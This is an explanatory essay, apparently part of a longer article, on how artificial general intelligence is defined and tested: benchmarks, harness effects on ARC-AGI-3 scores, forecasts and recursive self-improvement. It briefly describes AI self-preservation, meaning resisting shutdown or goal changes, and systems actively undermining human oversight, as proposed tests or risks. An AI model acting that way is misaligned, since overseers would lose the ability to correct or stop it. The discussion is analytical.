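# Self-improvement, loss of human control and sentience as tests for artificial general intelligence

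## What an operational definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence of broad scope, usually compared with that of humans. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, is limited to one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People disagree about what else a machine needs to count as AGI. Most published definitions are based on how well a system performs tasks compared with some group of people. In interviews and public argument, people also ask whether a system improves itself, whether humans no longer control its decisions, or whether it feels and wants to go on existing. A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

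### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that artificial general intelligence and nanotechnology would have military consequences far beyond what the Pentagon then envisioned. *AGI*, an undated briefing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reproduces his definition. It covers systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and could replace a human mind at almost any stage of industrial or military work.

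The people who made the term common had not read him. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and had no good title for it. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked his friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it, but he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim, which Goertzel credits to John Searle, that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Goertzel also conceded that "general" was slightly wrong, since any real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

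The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) defines AGI systems, "loosely speaking", as ones that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, can learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation, and have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". The editors preferred this to "human-level intelligence" because human ability is so uneven that they saw no good way to apply the comparison to machines built very differently. The field's founding text thus mentions self-control but contains rather little about outperforming people at tasks.

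Most later definitions instead rely on the work a system can do or its economic effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR lists definitions based on economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. For its own purposes, it uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

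Outside the technical literature, the meaning of "AGI" has drifted further. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or "something else, like does it have a soul or is it conscious?" *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, also treats "superintelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) general although they were barely articulate.

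### Tests, criteria and indicators

An operational definition specifies what to observe and what result would count as a yes or a no. In the classic example, a 1950 paper, Alan Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. People with opposite views about the nature of thought can agree on who won, but a win may not settle whether machines can think. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a March 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen that METR cites, did not end the argument about AGI.

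The relation between a test and the thing tested therefore matters. Baking is a constitutive criterion for a bakery because it is part of what the word means, and a shop that bakes nothing is not one. The smell of fresh bread is only an indicator. It is decent evidence, but a bakery has no smell on its day off, and a supermarket can pump the scent through its vents. Baking is also necessary but not sufficient, since plenty of people bake at home. Baking and selling the results to the public are together roughly sufficient.

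Someone who says "it improves itself, so it's AGI" could mean that self-improvement is part of what makes a system AGI, or that it is evidence that a system is AGI. On the first reading, a machine that never changes its own design is not AGI, however capable it is. On the second, the same machine might still be AGI, and the speaker needs to give some reason to think that self-improvement and AGI go together. Public arguments about AGI seldom make clear which claim is meant, and objections that would defeat one often don't defeat the other.

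### What a definition needs before it can give a verdict

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets out what a definition of AGI needs for independent judges to agree on whether a system has met it. It proposes five criteria, each scored low, partial or high, and a separate audit of who controls the definition.

An operational definition of AGI needs a test that a system could fail. A definition scores high if other people could reproduce the result, and low if no possible result would count as failure. The test also has to establish breadth. Either the author fixes the range of domains before seeing how the system performs, or the system has to cope with conditions nobody prepared it for. Otherwise, someone could pick the tasks afterwards and call the system general because it does well on them.

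A definition can score high on Aguilera Briones's autonomy criterion either by requiring autonomy or by stating that answering prompts is enough, provided that it gives conditions a judge could check. The criterion therefore does not require AGI to set its own goals. A definition that does not address autonomy fails, because a judge could not tell whether an impressive chatbot's performance counts.

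A definition also needs either a comparison group or a precise absolute threshold. "Better than a human" could mean better than the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in the field or the whole of humanity, which are very different standards. Absolute thresholds matter for self-improvement, loss of control and sentience, because none of these is naturally a comparison with people.

The last scored criterion is stability over time. The threshold should be fixed in advance, and any change should be recorded and apply only to future results. Even an honest revision can lower a definition's rating. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines, publicly justified their move to a harder second version, but Aguilera Briones marks their definition down to "partial" because scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

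The audit then covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. It produces no score, because an author with a stake in the verdict can still be right. These questions matter in practice because OpenAI and Microsoft, with a great deal of money at stake, changed the role of AGI in their contract twice in seven years. According to the public reports that Aguilera Briones relies on, under the terms in force from 2019 it was initially up to OpenAI to determine that AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until then. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones, without saying why.

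None of the five families of definition in the preprint scores high on every criterion. This finding is tentative because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that nobody has yet checked whether other scorers would agree. The criteria also serve only public adjudication. A forecaster might reasonably prefer a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard. A test that gives some false alarms can still be a good early warning, even though false alarms would make it a bad definition of AGI for triggering a contract.

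### The case against any single definition

Some people think the search for a definition is misconceived. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers disagree about endlessly, because applying them is partly a form of praise. In the preprint, Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "intelligence" but leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the rival parties share an agreed example of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart go further in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which Aguilera Briones discusses. They think a single definition is neither available nor desirable, because disputes about AGI reflect real conflicts over which capacities and futures are worth building towards.

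If this is right, better machines will not end the argument, but definitions can still be useful. People have never agreed on what poverty is, yet governments set poverty lines and count who falls below them. Those counts are informative as long as readers remember that someone chose the line.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. It first considers the usual one-sentence definitions. "Human-level" has no fixed referent because humans differ so much, and humans are not very general anyway. They are very bad at large-scale arithmetic, for example. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because there are problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. If we restrict the problems to avoid this, the definition depends entirely on the restriction we choose.

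His alternative is to write AGI as a statement with blanks to fill in:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system and T is a family of tasks. The probability distribution μ describes how often each kind of task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, training examples, time and outside tools. One simple measure of generality is the average of Π over tasks drawn from μ, with A kept within B. A stricter one is the score that A reaches or beats on all but a small fraction δ of tasks. Majumdar argues that calling something AGI without specifying these terms is worse than false, because the claim is undefined.

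The details a definition leaves open can change whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a system scores 1 on every written task and 0 on every physical one, and the pass mark is an average of 0.9. If 95% of the tasks are written, the system averages 0.95 and passes. If half of them are written, the same system averages 0.5 and fails.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. At least for simple averages, a small change can do this only to a system already close to the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and we move 1% of the probability from some tasks to others, the average changes by at most 0.01. He argues too that no computable procedure, including one run by the system on itself, can correctly sort every possible system into AGI and not-AGI. That would be an obstacle for a machine that needed proof of its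 own generality before each round of self-improvement, but an examiner could still draw a few thousand tasks from μ and report one system's score with a margin of error.

A verdict of "AGI" is relative to a list of tasks, a standard and a budget. The verdict can be sound given those choices, but testing cannot show that they were the right ones.

### Three tests from public debate

Self-improvement, loss of control and sentience appear far more often in interviews and public debate than in formal definitions. None of the definitions that METR lists mentions any of them, although "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter is related to loss of control. People who favour these tests for AGI mostly imply them rather than write them down.

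On the self-improvement test, AGI has arrived when AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with humans contributing less and less. The early AGI researchers came closest to writing this test down. A library catalogue's description of Goertzel and Pennachin's book glosses general intelligence as "autonomous, self-reflective, self-improving, commonsensical intelligence", and Goertzel (2007) elsewhere described an AGI system as one with "the capacity to reflect on itself, to creatively learn and adapt". Neither text specifies how much improvement is required or how much human help is allowed. METR describes a different order of events, in which systems that are not yet AGI might automate much of AI research and thereby bring AGI closer. If that is possible, automating AI research is not sufficient for AGI.

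The control test rests mostly on imagery and has little formal support. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Musser opens his article on the meaning of AGI with HAL 9000 and Skynet, two film computers famous for escaping human control, and many readers presumably have something similar in mind. The closest formal criterion is Goertzel and Pennachin's "autonomous self-control", but a system can govern itself even if humans can still switch it off. METR treats loss of control as a risk of AGI, ranging from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it, and notes that weaker systems could produce lesser versions of these scenarios.

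Of the three tests, sentience has the most explicit backing, though not from the strongest sources. Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences, especially good or bad ones such as pleasure and pain. Agüera y Arcas reports the habit of equating AGI with consciousness but does not endorse it. The Hornet, a chief executive's business newsletter, lists inner experience as the third of four AGI thresholds, but acknowledges that there is no direct test for it. Kyambadde argues in a doctoral thesis that felt states make human intelligence self-directed, and that AGI research should therefore replicate the role they play. A machine might conceivably do that without feeling anything. The popular version of the test adds a wish to go on existing. The observable counterpart of that wish is self-preservation, meaning behaviour that keeps a system running or keeps its goals unchanged, whatever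 the cause. An observer can record that a machine resisted being switched off, but it is much harder to find out whether the machine minded, since one with no feelings might resist simply because it had a task to finish.

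## Definitions by performance, and the dates forecasters attach to them

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence concern only what a system can do, and are alternatives to the tests of self-improvement, loss of control and sentience. They differ widely in which tasks they cover and which people they compare the system with, and most do not say how well it must perform to qualify.

### Levels of AGI

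*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid of generality and performance. The grid has two columns for generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The six rows rate performance from level 0, no AI, to level 5, superhuman.

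An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. This is a much higher standard than the median adult's ability. For example, most adults can't play the violin, so the median violinist is far better at it than the median adult.

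AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI, and they match OpenAI's definition to "Exceptional AGI", two rows higher. So two people could agree on where a system sits in the grid and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

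To reach "Competent AGI", a system must match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks. The paper does not list those tasks or give a figure for "most", though it suggests the share should be very high and probably below 100%. It proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks, but does not provide one. DeepMind was apparently still collecting tests three years later, in the spring of 2026. Agentic Phenomenology's newsletter *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) lists a DeepMind taxonomy of ten cognitive domains, along with a $200,000 hackathon to produce evaluations.

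Without a benchmark, an examiner can still use the grid to show that a system is below a given level, by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Finding none doesn't prove that the system has reached the level, but it makes the examiner more confident that it has.

### Why the grid leaves out consciousness and autonomy

Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness and sentience because they want to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, and they count consciousness as a process. They argue that scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, and that what a machine can do is easier to measure and more important for its effects on the world.

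Both are good reasons to leave consciousness out of a measure of general intelligence, but neither shows that consciousness isn't part of general intelligence. Someone who thinks that nothing can be intelligent without feeling could accept both reasons and reply that the grid measures something other than intelligence. The paper also leaves the exclusion open to revision. A footnote says that research into the inner workings of models might one day make it possible to measure their processes, and that future definitions might use those measures.

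"Levels of AGI" has a separate table for autonomy. It runs from level 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to level 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. These levels describe the roles of the person and the machine, so someone who asks a language model to summarise documents is using it as a consultant, however capable it is.

Greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous arrangements but doesn't force anyone to adopt them. The paper compares this to self-driving cars. Once a car can drive itself anywhere, people may still drive by hand to teach a learner, to enjoy themselves, or because the sensors have failed. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and use it only as a tool. If this is right, humans could still make every decision after AGI arrives, and loss of control is not part of what AGI means. The paper mentions recursive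 self-improvement only once, in a list of things that some people speculate AGI systems might do.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed the pass mark that Morris and colleagues had left out. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. The theory draws on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. Many of the intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals are based on this theory.

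The definition takes ten broad abilities from that map and gives each of them ten points. Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with points of their own. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. A system that gets all 100 points is AGI. The published scores are:

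| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

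Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Neither model scored anything for storing new memories. In a typical question from that part of the test, the system must summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, so that they re-read everything each time. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", and expect this one to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

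Their choice to add up the scores soon drew an objection, because in a plain average great strength in one area can make up for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes measuring how coherent the ten abilities are instead. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the point, noting that a system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

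How close a model looks to AGI depends heavily on how its scores are averaged. If each ability is scored from 0 to 1, the arithmetic mean is (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)/10, which for GPT-5 is 0.57. The geometric mean is (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10), which for GPT-5 is 0 because one of its scores is 0. Both means equal 1 only when every score is 1. Since AGI requires 100%, the choice of mean affects how we describe progress but not which systems qualify.

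I find that the threshold itself is the weaker point.

A score of 100% requires mastery of every part of the test, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree. Two of the points are for calculus and one is for musical judgement, such as hearing which of two notes is higher. Many well-educated adults, the group named in the definition, have forgotten their calculus and would fall short of the pass mark.

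Hendrycks and colleagues also list several kinds of AI that people confuse with AGI and could arrive before or after it. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly more advanced systems. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Under these definitions, a machine could score 100% on the AGI tests and still be no use for designing its successor, because a well-educated adult usually can't do that either. A machine could also automate AI research while failing the tests of hearing and visual reasoning.

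### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter definition uses a different standard, "most economically valuable work", which is work that people pay for. The comparison group is "humans", which could mean the average worker or the best in each trade, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The definition includes autonomy, which Morris and colleagues keep separate.

Morris and colleagues like that economic value provides a yardstick and does not depend on how the machine works inside. But they object that some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and that legal or social reasons may keep people from using a system for valuable work it can do. In that case, a test based on economic effect would understate the machine's abilities.

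Definitions based on profit, such as the $100 billion one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, are even further from measuring intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as a counterexample because it has earned billions without being intelligent.

GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of realistic professional tasks, is the nearest thing to a direct test of the charter definition. The company Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, and in April 2026 it ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, with an Elo rating of 1785 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Elo ratings express how often one competitor beats another, so this result shows that GPT-5.5 did better than other models, but not whether it outperforms people at most of the work they do.

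### Learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet, the French computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that measuring skill is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program's skill after millions of games is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had.

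The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, applies this idea to AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything that people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human". ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then carry out a plan. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. The foundation's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

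Counting actions matters because a machine could otherwise win by trying everything. A player who needs 30 actions has learned the game from less experience than one who needs 3,000.

ARC Prize says humans can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Whether a model scoring 60% has reached "human level" therefore depends on whether we compare it with a typical tester or with what people can do collectively.

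Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

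Some of this may come from practice at this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. This is a serious problem for Chollet's definition, because the same score counts for less if the system has had more practice.

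### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize published a score of 62.7%. Both scores are correct. The model and the hidden set of games were the same, but the software connecting them was different.

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is a program that shows the model the current state of the game, passes its moves back, and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. In July OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in the official harness and found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and some brief notes. It also cut off the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

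OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with "compaction", in which the system summarises old material when the history gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both arrangements. Its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness at a lower effort, for about $19,000. The Provider Adapter run cost less because the model did not keep repeating work. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many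 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and were 3.66 times as fast.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

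There is a reasonable case for each score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down, and a common set-up is the only fair way to compare companies. In favor of the adapter score, human players keep their train of thought between moves, and the adapter contains no hints about the games and uses features that OpenAI provides in its products. I would not call either one the real score. The runs have different values of B, the budget of memory and tools in Majumdar's notation from the previous section, and a claim about Astra's generality needs to include that value.

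Other harnesses give the model more help. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that a software vendor's harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but nobody appears to have verified the company's figure.

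The phrase "as efficiently as a human" also doesn't specify which resource to count. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but it cost far more. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

### Minimal AGI

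Legg has since proposed a lower threshold for AGI with a harder test. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his definition from an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

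To qualify as minimal AGI, a system first has to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies if they find none. This search makes it harder for a developer to succeed by training on the test, because the developer doesn't know what the teams will try. But the result depends on how hard and how well the teams look.

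Legg compares the system with what most people do. This is a more lenient standard than Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI", because a typical person is well below the median skilled adult in most fields. But Legg's definition allows much less failure, since a single ordinary task that the system can't manage disqualifies it.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Astra is a good test case because its published scores are very high. On its release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

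Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. If breadth alone is enough, Astra is AGI too. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth counts only with reliable performance. They rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so Astra is at least that on their grid. Nobody can say whether it is "Competent AGI" without a benchmark that they did not build.

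Astra probably doesn't meet the ten-ability definition, although it has no official score. The August 2026 version of the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still has results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's mathematics would not raise the total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks there. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only three points short. GPT-5's other 40 missing points were in memory, vision, hearing, speed and general knowledge, and neither of Astra's headline scores is much evidence about those abilities. A system that can't store new memories can score at most 90%.

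We can't tell whether Astra meets the charter definition. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it. Even a very good result would cover only a sample of the economy.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the most direct evidence, but it is incomplete. Astra matched people at learning its games in one harness and fell short in the other. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it is "not claiming that it is AGI" now. It is also undecided whether Astra meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI, because a few benchmark scores can't replace months of searching for ordinary tasks that Astra fails.

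### How the wording moves the date

Forecasters have to choose a definition before they can give a date. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has two questions about AGI, each with its own checklist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence" and the "full automation of labour". The table gives the median date, or the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. The Metaculus dates are from July 2026.

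| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a typed Turing test, scores 90% at resolving ambiguous pronouns, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assembles a complicated model car from instructions, averages 90% on a broad academic exam, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems | October 2032 |
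| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
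| Legg, minimal AGI | An agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | An agent covers the entire range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

The AI Impacts survey is the clearest evidence that the wording of a question affects forecasts. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers surveyed put it 69 years later. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. Perhaps people who think about "occupations" picture surgeons and care workers, and find it harder to imagine machines replacing them. The answers depend too much on wording to treat 2047 as what AI researchers believe about AGI.

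The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which headlines tend to omit. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance. Someone who agreed, and who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrived before 2100, would give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall (0.8 × 0.5). The date by which they gave AGI an overall chance of 50% would therefore be later than 2050.

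Metaculus's checklists, by contrast, make it clear to anyone what would settle them, but they also show how a precise rule can stop being a good test of the idea behind it. Interpreting pronouns and doing school mathematics looked like good signs of general ability when the questions were written, but neither is difficult for a model that solves research problems. The "weakly general" question remains open partly because one system has to meet all the conditions, including limits on its training data. The model-car requirement probably explains much of the four-year gap between the two questions. Legg's definitions and the Forecasting Research Institute's exclude physical work, so a breakthrough in robotics could move the later Metaculus date without changing theirs.

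Different groups of people answered these questions, so wording can't account for all of the spread in their answers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given several forecasts, which allow a comparison within one person. According to Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), in January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical skill in the definition, and put AGI five to ten years away. By May he was saying about 2030. Later in the year he moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

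Progress in AI agents partly persuaded Hassabis, but he admitted that he also used some of his urgent language to get governments' attention. His standard may have shifted too. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports his later definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is easier to meet than one requiring all of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's strict January definition but expects no AGI this decade.

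*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. These results are a reason to expect the later dates in the table to move earlier, especially those from the 2023 survey. They are weaker evidence about the demanding definitions, because 18 months of fast progress on some tasks may not carry over to every occupation.

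## Recursive self-improvement as the test

Performance definitions are based on what a system can do when it is tested, whereas the self-improvement test depends on whether it goes on to build better AI with less and less human help. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for at least five different things, some of which happened years ago.

### Five things that share the name

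Self-play is the most familiar form of self-improvement. In 2017 DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no examples of good play. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, adjusted its neural network according to the results, and became stronger than any human at all three. But its engineers had written the learning procedure in advance and AlphaZero never altered it, so it did not get better at learning as it got better at the games.

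A model learns in use when the model itself changes while people are working with it. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so using the model does not change it. A model that kept rewriting its own weights would literally be improving itself, but it might still be useless at AI research.

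In AI-assisted development, humans decide what to build and machines help them build it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some early cases. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to find a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in such networks.

If AI research were fully automated, AI would choose the questions, run the experiments and train the next model without human involvement. That model would then take over the research.

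Self-improvement accelerates only if each round makes the next one quicker. A laboratory where machines did all the work could still make less progress every year if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

Researchers disagree about which of these count as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fade. That suits his aim of studying the whole range, but in this sense recursive self-improvement has been going on for a decade and can't be a mark of AGI. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reserved the term for a system that "gets better at getting better", and knew of no working example.

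Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Running the compiler on its own source code might make it 20% more efficient. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more the gains would stop. A system that bought itself more memory would not count either, according to Yampolskiy, because it would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

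People who use self-improvement as the test for AGI presumably mean full automation or an accelerating loop, since the other three are either common or irrelevant.

### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting an accelerating loop comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

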